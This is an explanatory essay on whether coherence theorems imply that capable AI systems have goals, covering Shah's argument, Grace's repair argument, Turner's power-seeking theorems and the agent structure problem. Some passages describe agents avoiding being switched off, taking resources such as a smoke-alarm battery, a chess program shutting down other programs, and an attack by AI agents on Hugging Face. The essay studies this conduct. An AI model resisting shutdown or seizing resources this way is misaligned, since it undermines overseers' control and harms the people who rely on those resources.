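*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one class of problems, a random policy's values are enough to find a right answer. In these tasks, such as mathematical questions, a language model writes an answer piece by piece and learns only at the end whether it is right. The random policy itself would almost never write a right answer, but its value for a piece of text is proportional to the chance that continuing at random ends in one. If a right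 answer exists, always choosing the piece with the highest value must lead to one, because any piece with a value above zero leaves a right answer within reach.

A constant policy can be a worse starting point for improvement than a random one. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has three actions. The first ends the task with no reward, the second ends it with a reward of 10, and the third gives a reward of 9 and lets the agent choose again. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so taking the third action forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Under a policy that always takes the first action, the three actions have values of 0, 10 and 9, because the agent would earn nothing more after the third. The greedy choice is therefore the second action, for a total of 10. Under a uniformly random policy, the third action has a value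 of about 17, because the agent sometimes goes on to collect further rewards, so the greedy choice is the third action, which is optimal.

### Twitching, and keeping to the left wall

A constant policy can succeed only when a single action suits the task from beginning to end. Always playing rock wins every round against someone who always plays scissors. A robot that always goes south will reach the charger if it starts in the hall, and the twitching robot will stay on the charger if somebody puts it there. (Whether one can describe it as maximising something is a separate question.)

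A slightly more complicated rule can do far better. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on when agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure, gives the example of a robot that gets through a maze by following the left wall. It takes the leftmost opening at each junction and turns round at dead ends. This always works if the maze has no loops. The robot travels along each passage once in each direction, so it covers a maze with n junctions and dead ends in at most 2(n − 1) moves. If there are 100 junctions and dead ends, that is at most 198 moves, compared with a bound of 19,602 for a random walk.

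The rule can fail if there are loops. Suppose a corridor runs round a square block, with the exit in the corridor's outer wall. If the robot starts with its left side against the block, it will circle forever and pass the exit on its right each time.

The wall-following rule is a better counterexample to the necessity claim for anyone unconvinced by astronomically large tables. It fits in one sentence and works even in new loop-free mazes. It contains no map or representation of the exit. A robot can follow it without understanding anything, although someone who understood mazes had to come up with it.

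Changing the maze shows that the exit has little influence on the robot's choices. If the exit is three steps away on the right and there is a long system of passages on the left, the robot will explore all of the passages first. A robot that could see the exit and wanted to get out would turn right. The essay argues from this example that a test for agency needs diverse environments, because a policy that is clearly not an agent may do well in a very simple set.

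### Knowledge that never reaches the motors

The wall-following robot acts well despite knowing almost nothing. Shah's harder case is a robot that can predict the world accurately and knows how to change it, but just twitches.

There is a good case for calling this robot intelligent. A chess master who becomes completely paralysed still understands chess. And if a technician connected a screen to the part of the robot that makes predictions, the screen would show accurate predictions. The screen would add no knowledge, so the robot must already have had it.

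The comparison with the paralysed chess master is weaker than it looks, because the chess master still has preferences about the game and would play good moves if cured. Connecting the robot's predictions to its motors wouldn't be enough to make it do anything in particular. Somebody would also have to add a way of choosing among the predicted futures, and the skill would then belong to the new machine. If somebody replaced the predicting part with a brick of the same weight, the robot would twitch exactly as before. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes agent behaviour as making things go differently from how they would have gone by default, which the robot's knowledge doesn't do.

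The robot is therefore intelligent only in the sense that it contains a lot of knowledge, which it can't use to accomplish anything.

A defender of the necessity claim might reply that the robot's knowledge requires a goal. A predictor with limited computing power can't calculate everything, so it may have to choose the calculations that will improve its forecasts most, and that choice would be goal-directed behaviour inside the robot. But some predictors make no such choice. A simple weather model runs the same equations for every point on its grid, whatever the forecast turns out to be. It is less clear that a fixed routine like this could produce knowledge as broad as that of Shah's robot.

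## Can any behaviour be described as maximising a utility function?

Shah's 2018 post contains a recipe for turning any fixed policy into a perfect maximiser. It scores every possible action by comparing it with what the policy would do:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a run is the sum of the scores at each step. A robot that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum.

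### Two actions and two steps

Suppose the robot in the kitchen can only twitch or stand still, and a run lasts two steps. A table for this robot needs three entries: one for the first step, one for after a twitch and one for after standing still. For the twitching robot, all three are "twitch". For a randomly drawn policy, suppose that three coin tosses gave "stand still" for the first step, "stand still" after a twitch and "twitch" after standing still. The recipe gives each robot its own utility function:

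| Run | Utility for the twitching robot | Utility for the randomly drawn policy |
|---|---|---|
| twitch, twitch | 2 | 0 |
| twitch, stand still | 1 | 1 |
| stand still, twitch | 1 | 2 |
| stand still, stand still | 0 | 1 |

The twitching robot twitches twice and scores 2 out of 2. The robot with the random table stands still, then twitches, and also scores 2 out of 2. The recipe works for the six other ways to fill in the table too. It also works if the robot's surroundings are unpredictable, because the robot scores 1 at each step whatever it observes.

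By the same construction, the robot that walks into a closed door until its battery dies is a perfect maximiser. But the function doesn't help us predict what the robot will do, because we have to know its policy before we can write the function down.

### Runs that can end early

Shah took the idea from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who propose in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to train AI systems on a reward function learned from users' feedback. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they consider the set H of all histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. If H isn't empty, one can reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any optimal policy for this reward will stay within H.

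One of the paper's authors commented on Shah's post that his version needs a correction. Suppose the robot can also press its own off switch, which ends a run that would otherwise last ten steps. Its policy is to press the switch immediately and to twitch if it is still running after that. Under Shah's formula, this policy scores only 1, because the run ends at the first step. A robot that stands still at the first step and then twitches nine times scores 9, so the policy does not maximise the function that was constructed to make it optimal.

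The remedy is to give no utility from the first deviation onward. The robot that stands still then scores 0 in total, and the one that presses the switch scores 1. This works in general. Two robots that behave identically up to some step have the same score at that point. If one then departs from the policy while the other follows it, the one that departs never scores again, and the other scores at least one more point.

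Shah accepted the correction and explained that he had been assuming endless runs, in which no robot can gain extra steps by deviating. But the corrected function no longer distinguishes between policies that differ only in what they do after a deviation, so it doesn't determine what the robot would do if somebody forced it to deviate.

### Policies that toss coins

The recipe assumes that the policy takes one particular action after each history, which a random-action policy doesn't. Suppose a robot twitches with probability p and otherwise stands still, and that the two actions are worth x and y, including whatever follows from them. Its expected utility is

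p × x + (1 − p) × y.

If a robot twitches with probability p and otherwise stands still, and twitching has utility x and standing still has utility y, its expected utility is px + (1 − p)y. The robot does best by always twitching if x is larger, and by always standing still if y is larger. Tossing a coin is optimal only if x and y are equal, in which case always twitching and always standing still are optimal too. Icard (2019) explains in *Why Be Random?* that expected utility is linear in the probabilities however many actions there are, so randomising between actions never gives higher expected utility than always taking the best of them. A random-action policy can therefore tie with other optimal policies, but it can never be the only optimal one.

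Scoring each action by how often a random policy takes it does not make that policy the only optimal one. If a robot twitches with probability 0.7 and otherwise stands still, twitching scores 0.7 and standing still scores 0.3. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per step, while a robot that always twitches scores 0.7. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin is optimal only if both actions are equally good, in which case every other way of choosing between them is optimal too.

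In the discussion beneath his post, Shah said that if a robot powered by random numbers breaks down, it must have been maximising a function that gives a utility of 1 to its breaking at that exact moment. This describes one run rather than the policy. Before the run, a robot tossing a fair coin had a one in four chance of producing any particular two-step sequence, while a fixed table could have produced it with certainty. So Shah's claim that we can view any policy as a maximiser is true of random-action policies only in the weak sense that they can tie with other policies for the highest expected utility.

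This is compatible with random play being useful in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent whose probabilities are fixed, there is always a single move that does at least as well as any mixture. Randomising is strictly better if the opponent learns the player's probabilities before choosing a move, but Icard's argument doesn't cover that case because it relies on the assumption that the agent's choice doesn't affect the state of the world.

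Icard finds an advantage in randomness for agents with limited memory. Suppose the robot's room sensor has failed, it can't remember its own moves, and the door between the kitchen and the bedroom is shut. If it always goes east, it gets stuck in the hall, and if it always goes south, it never leaves the kitchen. If it tosses a fair coin between east and south at each step, it reaches the study after four steps on average and stays there, because both moves now lead into a wall. No policy of always making the same move can get it to the study. A robot that could remember one move would do better by going east and then south, so tossing a coin is best only among robots without memory.

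### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

If almost any behaviour maximises something, it may seem odd that there is a famous theorem about utility maximisation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in 1947. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the theorem for lotteries over histories, with four axioms:

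- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** the agent likes A at least as much as B if and only if it still does when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

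An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The utility numbers come from the continuity axiom. Suppose a robot would rather be on its charger than in the hall, and would rather be in the hall than stranded in the kitchen. We can give the charger a utility of 1 and the kitchen 0. If the robot is indifferent between the hall and a lottery with a 40% chance of the charger and a 60% chance of the kitchen, the hall gets 0.4. To satisfy the axioms, the robot must then prefer an even chance of the charger or the kitchen, which is worth 0.5, to the certainty of the hall.

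Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten describes them all. Ten numbers are also enough to describe every choice between the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and the numbers can take any values. Shah points out that in a perfectly predictable world, where nobody needs probabilities, the theorem requires little more than transitivity. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could show that an AI system is dangerous from transitivity alone, and he seems to be right.

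The philosopher James Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, objects to treating "maximise expected utility" as advice, because you are already doing so if your preferences satisfy the axioms, and you have no utility function to maximise in this way if they don't. In his view, the real advice is to attend to the axioms.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has preferences, and it is doubtful whether the twitching robot has any. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. One could ask what the robot would choose if it had plenty of time to think, but Shah replies that one could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock. Inferring the robot's preferences from its behaviour would just be using the recipe again.

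Dropping the completeness requirement wouldn't exclude the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences, and most decision theorists require only that one could complete an agent's preferences without breaking the other rules. A robot with no preferences meets this requirement, since one could fill in any consistent set.

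### Histories and states of the world

How much the axioms rule out depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories and the world is predictable, we see the robot end up with only one of the histories it could have had. We can always rank that history above the rest, and the robot can't contradict the ranking later because it never faces the same choice again.

If outcomes are states of the world, they can recur. Suppose the robot walks clockwise round the four rooms forever, and each move uses a little charge that it would rather keep. No set of scores for the rooms can make this the best policy, because the robot would do better to go to the highest-scoring room and stay there. A utility function over histories can make it the best policy by assigning a point to every clockwise move.

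The twitching robot passes even this stricter test. If every room has the same score and twitching isn't penalised, no other behaviour would score higher. Shah also doubts that we should assume an AI system's utility depends only on states. Such a function can't represent everything people care about. For example, people care whether someone bought or stole a painting, but the function gives both histories the same utility if they end in the same state.

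Bowling and colleagues study a restriction between the two. For any preferences that satisfy the four axioms, they define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened so far. If the reward can depend only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, without discounting, this axiom requires the agent to be indifferent about which of two equally likely histories begins with an extra step.

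This axiom excludes some randomly drawn policies. In the two-step example, the randomly drawn policy stands still and then twitches. If rewards depend only on the latest observation and action and aren't discounted, twitching and then standing still earns the same total, so no such reward can rank the policy's actual run above every other. A reward of 1 for each twitch meets the restriction and makes the twitching robot optimal. A stricter definition of utility therefore doesn't necessarily match what we mean by a goal any better.

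### Money pumps and carousels

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, the trick that cost the fruit trader three cents. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a version with only one payment. Suppose the trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. She swaps her apple for a cherry and the cherry for a banana, both for free, then pays to swap the banana for the apple she started with. Gustafsson argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory, not just transitivity.

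If the trader thinks ahead, she will realise that once she has B, she will pay to get A. Swapping C for B then amounts to swapping C for A minus the payment, and she prefers C to A even if A is free. So she accepts C, refuses to trade further, and never pays anything. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and offers a modified money pump meant to work even on people who think ahead.

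The trader has another defence, which doesn't require foresight. A child who pays for a carousel ride gets off where she got on, with less money. Nobody thinks she is irrational, because she was paying for the ride. The trader could likewise say that having A after a round of swaps is a different outcome from having had A all along, and that the difference is worth more to her than the payment. If so, her preferences aren't circular, and nobody has exploited her.

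Philosophers call this fine individuation, because it divides outcomes more finely than "having A" does. Dreier argues that it makes intransitive preferences impossible to detect from behaviour. To detect them, we would have to see someone choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. But she makes these choices at different times and from different options, so "Y when I could have had X" might not be the same thing to her as "Y when I could have had Z". We can't test which of those two she prefers by offering her both, because then neither description would be true of her options.

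Dreier thinks this is a serious problem, because an axiom that no behaviour can violate seems trivial. He proposes asking people whether they really distinguished between outcomes so finely. If they didn't, we can conclude that their preferences are inconsistent. Shah read Dreier's paper after publishing his own post and wrote that the paper has basically all of the post's technical content.

Asking people what they want works, but asking a lookup table wouldn't settle much, because its answer would be just another entry in the table. A randomly drawn table might pay for a series of swaps that left it with the same item it started with, and its utility function would still assign the maximum utility to doing so. We can say that it lost something only if we already know that it wanted the money.

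### From utility functions to goals

Every fixed policy maximises some utility function. The twitching robot has a fixed policy but no goal, so maximising some utility function does not entail having goals. The theorem claim therefore fails at its last step, which relies on that entailment.

This doesn't show that maximisers lack goals, or that an agent with goals could pursue them well without being a maximiser. One reviewer of Shah's post thought the coherence arguments applied only to agents that already have goals, and were meant to show that such agents should maximise expected utility. That would be a reasonable use of the theorem, but it wouldn't tell us which agents have goals.

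Shah also distinguishes a system that chooses its actions by consulting an explicit utility function from one that we can merely describe as a maximiser. He expects the first kind to be goal-directed most of the time, because a utility function has to be relatively simple for a system to represent it explicitly. The function that the recipe builds from a random table is about as long as the table. Simplicity could therefore be the further premise that the argument needs, as could assumptions about what the agent cares about or how people train it.

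## What further premise would make a capable agent goal-directed?

A reviewer of Shah's post wrote that the post matters because it limits the valid arguments for worrying about goal-directed AI, and Shah agreed. Shah thought the case for expecting goal-directed systems rested on intuitions, because no theorem establishes it. An argument from capability to goals therefore needs a further premise about the agent or how it came to exist. A useful premise would exclude the twitching robot without assuming that the agent has a goal. It should also have implications for a competent lookup table.

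### A simple goal

Fernandez looks for the missing premise in his test of whether to model a system as a maximiser. One advantage of such a model is that it can be quicker to use. For example, you can predict a chess program's moves by asking what you would play to win, instead of working through its source code on paper.

Explaining an agent's behaviour by a goal can also be shorter than explaining it without one. This isn't true of the twitching robot, because a one-line program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts its behaviour as well as a much longer program that models the whole world and searches for the best behaviour.

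A long lookup table gets the opposite result. Suppose a table with thousands of rows takes the robot to the charger whichever doors are shut. A short program with a map of the house and a rule for finding open routes would reproduce every row, so the shortest way to predict the table is to treat it as a planner. The test therefore counts the table as goal-directed, regardless of its internal mechanism.

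Fernandez expects that the best way to model most systems more intelligent than us will be as maximisers, or something close, and that such systems will tend to seek computing power and ensure their own survival. The first claim is the premise he needs, and he leaves the argument for it to another post.

Shah replied that the test is too broad. For many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. One answer in the discussion was that a mouse also has goals and is harmless, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. That explains why the laptop is harmless, but it doesn't address Shah's other objection, that the test's result may reflect how little the observer knows about laptops.

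Another reader pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, you would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then you could probably answer the question you cared about, such as whether the system would deceive you, without mentioning maximisers.

Shah told Grace that he thinks the argument for dangerous behaviour holds if you start by assuming that an agent cares about things, and that those things are probably simple. But you have then assumed goal-directedness from the start and are working out its consequences.

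The commenter who had corrected Shah's formula argued that physical limits rule out policies that are effectively random over long histories, because the table for such a policy would be larger than the universe. Real AI systems must therefore be more orderly. Shah answered that one could still build a robot that twitches at random. Limits on storage favour short programs, and "always twitch" is about as short as a program can be. A short program could even imitate a randomly drawn policy by scrambling the digits of the history in a fixed way and using the result to pick an action. Assuming that policies are simple therefore doesn't rule out the counterexamples. Assuming that goals are simple presupposes that the agent has a goal.

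### Repairing inconsistent preferences

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but she thinks the useful question is which behaviours it makes more likely. Even if some utility function fits a creature's behaviour, the creature may be in conflict with itself, and the conflict may eventually change how it acts.

She calls her twitching creature Alex. Suppose Alex would prefer to do something other than this series of twitches. If Alex can notice and correct the mismatch, it will start to behave differently, even though no observer could have proved that the twitching was a mistake. She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

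In another of her examples, a shopping assistant called Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting an evenings-only deal. It now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The bot would have no reason to change if it wanted that exact sequence of purchases, but if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards.

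Grace also argues that repairs of this kind tend to make a creature more goal-directed. Suppose a creature's price for a red ball wavers between ten and fifteen blue balls. Somebody could sell it a red ball for fifteen, buy it back for ten, and leave the creature five blue balls poorer. The creature is much more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a taste for one precise sequence of trades or an unrelated desire. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. She thinks few repairs would produce anything like the twitching robot, though someone could build one on purpose.

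The pressure can come from the agent itself, from whoever designs or selects it, or from competition with more coherent agents. For an agent to reform itself, AI Impacts says that something like four conditions must hold:

- the agent can detect the inconsistency;
- the likely losses are large enough for it to bother;
- the prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent, and it doesn't conclude that losing money must be good because each of the trades was good;
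- it can alter its own preferences.

A twitching robot made of a random number generator wired to motors meets none of these. A lookup table has no part that could notice a bad row or rewrite it. If the table controls a robot, its designer could watch the robot push against the shut door, dislike the result and add some rows, and the robot would then reach the charger more often. But the preference for reaching the charger was the designer's, and the longer table still only looks up the next action. Yudkowsky has allowed for a similar exception, suggesting that somebody might get a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on a huge scale while preventing it from optimising itself, and that such a system might not look coherent to us.

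In the comments on her essay, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Grace distinguished weak goals, where a system has some sort of drive towards something at least some of the time, from strong ones, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence could push a system from weak goals towards strong ones. He had objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals, which mathematics alone doesn't support. He thought, for example, that it might be inaccurate to describe a superintelligent expert system as caring about anything.

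They agreed that the force is probably absent in a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is elsewhere. Some of the confusion came from the word "imply", which in ordinary speech often means "make probable". Rob Bensinger, another participant, suggested "entail", and Shah's post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Human behavior is some evidence that the force can be weak. Grace notes that people make incoherent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which the popular answers break the independence axiom. People still do this after hundreds of thousands of years of human existence. She doesn't treat this as decisive, because a well-designed machine might be able to reform itself much more easily than we can.

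Richard Ngo, another participant in the discussion, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a maximiser in the sense Grace needs. If its preferences are just tendencies in its behaviour, Shah's original objection applies again. If they are something inside the agent, nobody has explained what. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that real people have health points.

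Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system for deciding which patients doctors should treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about the doctors, but he thought that someone building an artificial liver would learn nothing from the aim of maximising its health points, because a liver consists of cells, tissues and chemical pathways. The same seems true of lookup tables. A utility function may neatly summarise a table's behaviour, but an engineer could not learn from it how the table works.

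It is also doubtful that an agent which repaired all its exploitable flaws would become an expected utility maximiser. AI Impacts reports this as part of what coherence arguments claim, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes it in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*. The completeness axiom is a natural one to question. Suppose a collector prefers a violin to the same violin with a scratch, but can't rank either against a painting. She isn't indifferent, because if she thought the violin and the painting equally good, she would prefer the painting to the scratched violin. No utility function describes her preferences, since any numbers we choose will rank the painting above or below at least one of the violins.

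The collector seems exploitable, because she might swap the violin for the painting and then the painting for the scratched violin, objecting to neither swap, and end up with something worse than she started with. But she can prevent this without ranking the painting, by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. After the first swap she would then keep the painting, as if it were better than the scratched violin. The rule closes part of the gap at that point, but her original preferences haven't changed, and she could just as well have kept the violin. Having a utility function that describes one's preferences is therefore not necessary for having goals, as the collector shows, and not sufficient either, as the twitching robot shows.

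### Caring about states of the world

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, reviewed Shah's post and accepted its main argument, but doubted that Yudkowsky had meant the claim Shah argued against. She read him as claiming that if we assume an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. She conceded that even this claim tells us very little unless we restrict the utility function, and thought it would tell us more if rewards depended on the state of the world. She took the lesson of Shah's post to be that researchers should look for the right setting and assumptions.

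Another commenter made the restriction more precise by proposing that the agent's utility should depend only on the state of the world, and that the state shouldn't contain a record of the agent's actions. Without the second condition, the restriction would rule nothing out. If the robot in the house kept a log of its moves, a utility function over states could reward whichever moves were in the log, and Shah's recipe would work again.

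A milder proposal lets the agent care about the past but requires some consistency over time. If the robot prefers one hour in the study to one hour in the hall, it must also prefer two hours in the study to two hours in the hall, and the same must hold for any length of time. The reader who suggested this thought it would still capture everything we care about and would block Shah's way of justifying arbitrary behaviour.

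Shah responded to such proposals by asking why we should expect an AI system to have the required kind of preferences. He could think of reasons, for example that people will want systems that care about the state of the world. But such a reason is already enough to conclude that the system will be goal-directed, without using the theorem about utility.

The twitching robot satisfies these restrictions too, if it is indifferent between the rooms. To exclude it, we have to add that the robot prefers some state it could reach to the one it is in. Adding this nearly amounts to saying that the robot has a goal, and it is no longer a technical condition on utility functions.

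Kosoy made a second argument when Shah objected that a system can plan without seeking resources or power. His example was Google Maps, which only finds good routes. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a model that people have given it, while she was talking about generally intelligent agents, which construct sophisticated models of the world from little prior knowledge. She argued that any sufficiently sophisticated model implies that things like resources are useful for reaching other ends.

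Kosoy's definition excludes Shah's knowledgeable twitching robot, which seems to be a counterexample because it might have a superb model of the world, including the usefulness of batteries, and still only twitch. For her, constructing models mostly means adapting effectively to a large class of environments, whatever the agent's algorithm looks like inside, and the twitching robot doesn't adapt to any. A sufficiently large lookup table might still qualify. Her premise is therefore mainly about how widely a policy succeeds and has little to do with restricting the utility function.

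### Typical rewards

One can also concede that some utility functions make twitching optimal but argue that they are rare or special. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares try to express mathematically the old idea that agents with very different goals will want the same resources. They prove, roughly, that if an agent could use additional resources to carry out a strategy with strictly higher utility, then every optimal strategy uses additional resources.

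Suppose a robot gets one unit of utility for each box it stacks in the study, and its battery lasts for ten boxes. A spare battery in the bedroom would last for ten more, and fetching it takes as much charge as stacking two boxes. With the spare battery, the robot can stack 18 boxes instead of ten, so its best plan is to take the battery, even if somebody is relying on it to power a smoke alarm. If the robot also gave enough weight to keeping the alarm working, its best plan would be to leave the battery alone.

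The twitching robot doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption that more resources would help. Under the utility function that Shah's recipe gives it, it already has the highest possible score, and it would lose points if it stopped twitching to fetch a battery. The argument's conclusion that the best strategies use more resources follows almost directly from the assumption that those resources would help.

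Turner's power-seeking theorems start with a probability distribution over reward functions and describe what the optimal policy does for most of them, without making such an assumption about any particular agent. Suppose the reward for each of the four rooms in the house is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the robot is patient enough that a few moves make no difference to its total reward. The best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward and stay there. That room is the kitchen one time in four, so twitching in the kitchen forever is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions. In a building with 100 rooms, it would be optimal for only 1 in 100.

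The same counting suggests that most agents would avoid being switched off. If "off" is a fifth state with a random reward, and the robot can never leave it, being off is the best outcome for one-fifth of the reward functions. For the other four-fifths, the robot does best to stay on and keep its access to the rooms. Turner's general result is that as agents become more farsighted, optimal policies tend to keep more final states within reach. He accepts that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, and claims only that most aren't like this.

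But the counting depends on what receives the rewards. Suppose we assign a random utility to each ten-step history in the four-room house. The robot has six possible actions at each step, so there are 6¹⁰ histories, or about 60 million. Each first action begins 6⁹ of them, so each is equally likely to begin the best one. The robot has no more reason to leave the kitchen than to twitch, and no particular reason to keep its options open. Its best history is a random sequence of actions, so it would look like a robot with a randomly drawn policy. One reviewer of Shah's post made the same distinction, saying that an agent with a utility function drawn uniformly over histories would have a low chance of being goal-directed.

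So typical rewards imply purposeful behaviour only if they already attach to states. Turner's premise therefore can't replace the previous one, but it does show that agents which care about states will rarely just twitch.

People don't choose reward functions at random. Turner acknowledged that someone could object on these grounds, but he didn't think it mattered much, because the theorems still show the underlying pressures of optimisation. He also said that a version of the result holds for any distribution over reward functions, but then one can't know in advance which final states the optimal policies will favour.

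In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the broader idea that advanced AI systems will seek power because it is useful for so many goals. He begins with a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to realise a wide range of final goals. It doesn't follow that the agent will try to attain them. Inheriting a fortune would help most people with their plans, but few spend their lives trying to inherit one, because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail.

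A commenter on Shah's post observed that chess programs now play better than any human and would benefit from more memory, but nobody has seen one shut down other programs to get it. Another commenter described how this could happen by accident. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may shut down a program other than the one responsible. A chess program that learns how to search might therefore learn to search very widely early in a game, because this leaves it more memory later and so improves its play. It would gain the memory without having any representation of memory or of the other programs.

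The story is speculative, and its author admitted that the chess program AlphaZero's learning process might not pick up the benefit. If it did happen, it would be because training reinforced whatever led to wins, and the program would not need to want memory.

### Training that grades outcomes

In 2026, a commenter complained that Shah's objection had lost track of the original argument. The commenter imagined an AI system that, like the trader who pays to swap fruit in a circle, makes circular trades in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. The commenter argued that circular paths would get bad grades, much as natural selection works against wasteful animals. Training would remove even an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, although a system with that preference is conceivable. As evidence, the commenter cited the attack by AI agents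 on the AI company Hugging Face, which the commenter thought succeeded because the agents lacked such preferences.

Another participant replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and one has to supply a reason why. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will seek resources and power. Shah was arguing that the second part isn't enough by itself. For instance, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act randomly from moment to moment, and perfect success at this would be harmless. Training on outcomes is a good reason to supply for the first part, and developers already train AI systems this way when they reward them for reaching answers that a program can check.

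The same participant expects, for this and other reasons, that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But there is no proof that they must, and the participant thinks the exception could be important for making AI safe. One could avoid the gap by defining a coherent agent as one that brings about future outcomes effectively. Coherence would then imply goals, but only because the definition already included them.

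When Shah wrote the post, he doubted that large-scale reinforcement learning alone would produce general AI. He later thought it had a better chance, so he became more inclined to expect powerful systems to be goal-directed, though he still thought it was unclear whether reinforcement learning would make them so.

This premise deals with the twitching robot better than the others do. If the robot earns a reward only for reaching the charger, twitching in the kitchen earns nothing, and training will change the policy as soon as it finds a better one. The premise doesn't require the robot to have had preferences beforehand. It does depend on what the trainers reward, since giving a point for each twitch would train the robot to twitch.

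The lookup table is a harder case, because a grade depends only on what the robot does. Suppose all the doors are open during training. The four-line policy and a planner with a map both reach the charger in two moves, so they get the same grade, although only the planner would cope if somebody later shut the door between the hall and the study.

Training with different doors shut would distinguish the planner from the four-line policy. The house has four doors, so there are 16 possible combinations of open and shut doors, and the robot can get from the kitchen to the charger in seven of them. The planner succeeds in all seven and the four-line policy in only four. But a longer table would also succeed in all seven, so training that scored only outcomes would rate it and the planner equally.

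## Does success in many environments force a policy to have internal structure?

A building larger than the four-room house has more combinations of open and shut doors, so a lookup table needs more rows, while a planner's program stays about the same length. Several researchers have tried to turn this observation into a theorem that would let us infer a policy's internal structure from the range of environments in which it succeeds.

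### The agent structure problem

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) describes a theorem he would like to see. Under this theorem, a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states would very likely contain a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof. Kwa's wording left out "robustly", which Wentworth later restored.

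Wentworth defines a search process as a part that takes any of a fairly broad range of problems and returns a plan that solves the given problem. It need not try every action in turn. The world model is a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Both parts must be separable from the rest of the system, exchanging information with it only through these inputs and outputs. Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had such parts, which rules out the coherence theorems.

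In the discussion beneath *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint looked for counterexamples. One was a computer running a script that waits 24 hours and then takes over many other computers through a flaw nobody else knows about. The computer has a large effect on distant machines without modelling or planning anything. Another reader answered that the script stops working once somebody patches the flaw, whereas an agent would look for a new one. Requiring robustness therefore excludes the script.

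Flint's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose the robot doesn't know which doors are shut. It starts with a rough route, then repeatedly draws several random floor plans, scores each by how well it fits what the robot has seen, and nudges the route towards what would work better on each plan, in proportion to the plan's score. Flint argues that the robot should end up with the same route as a planner that first works out its beliefs about the doors. But an engineer who searched the robot's memory would never find a map of those beliefs, and might be unable to tell which instructions model the building and which plan the route.

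Flint conceded that this method generally needs more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version separates modelling from planning. Until someone proves this, a system may be able to choose actions for their outcomes without having the separate parts Wentworth wants to find.

### Filtering out the tables

Alex Altair, who led a small team on the problem in early 2024, sets out in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* what a theorem would have to define:

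- a class of environments that the policy might face;
- a class of policies, described so as to record how each one works as well as what it does;
- a performance measure, which gives each policy a single number for how well it has done across all the environments by time T;
- a filter, which keeps only some of the policies.

In the simplest filter, a policy π survives if

performance(π, T) ≥ r.

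Altair then asks how much agent structure the surviving policies must have. He takes a full agent to have roughly the three parts on Garrabrant's list: a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

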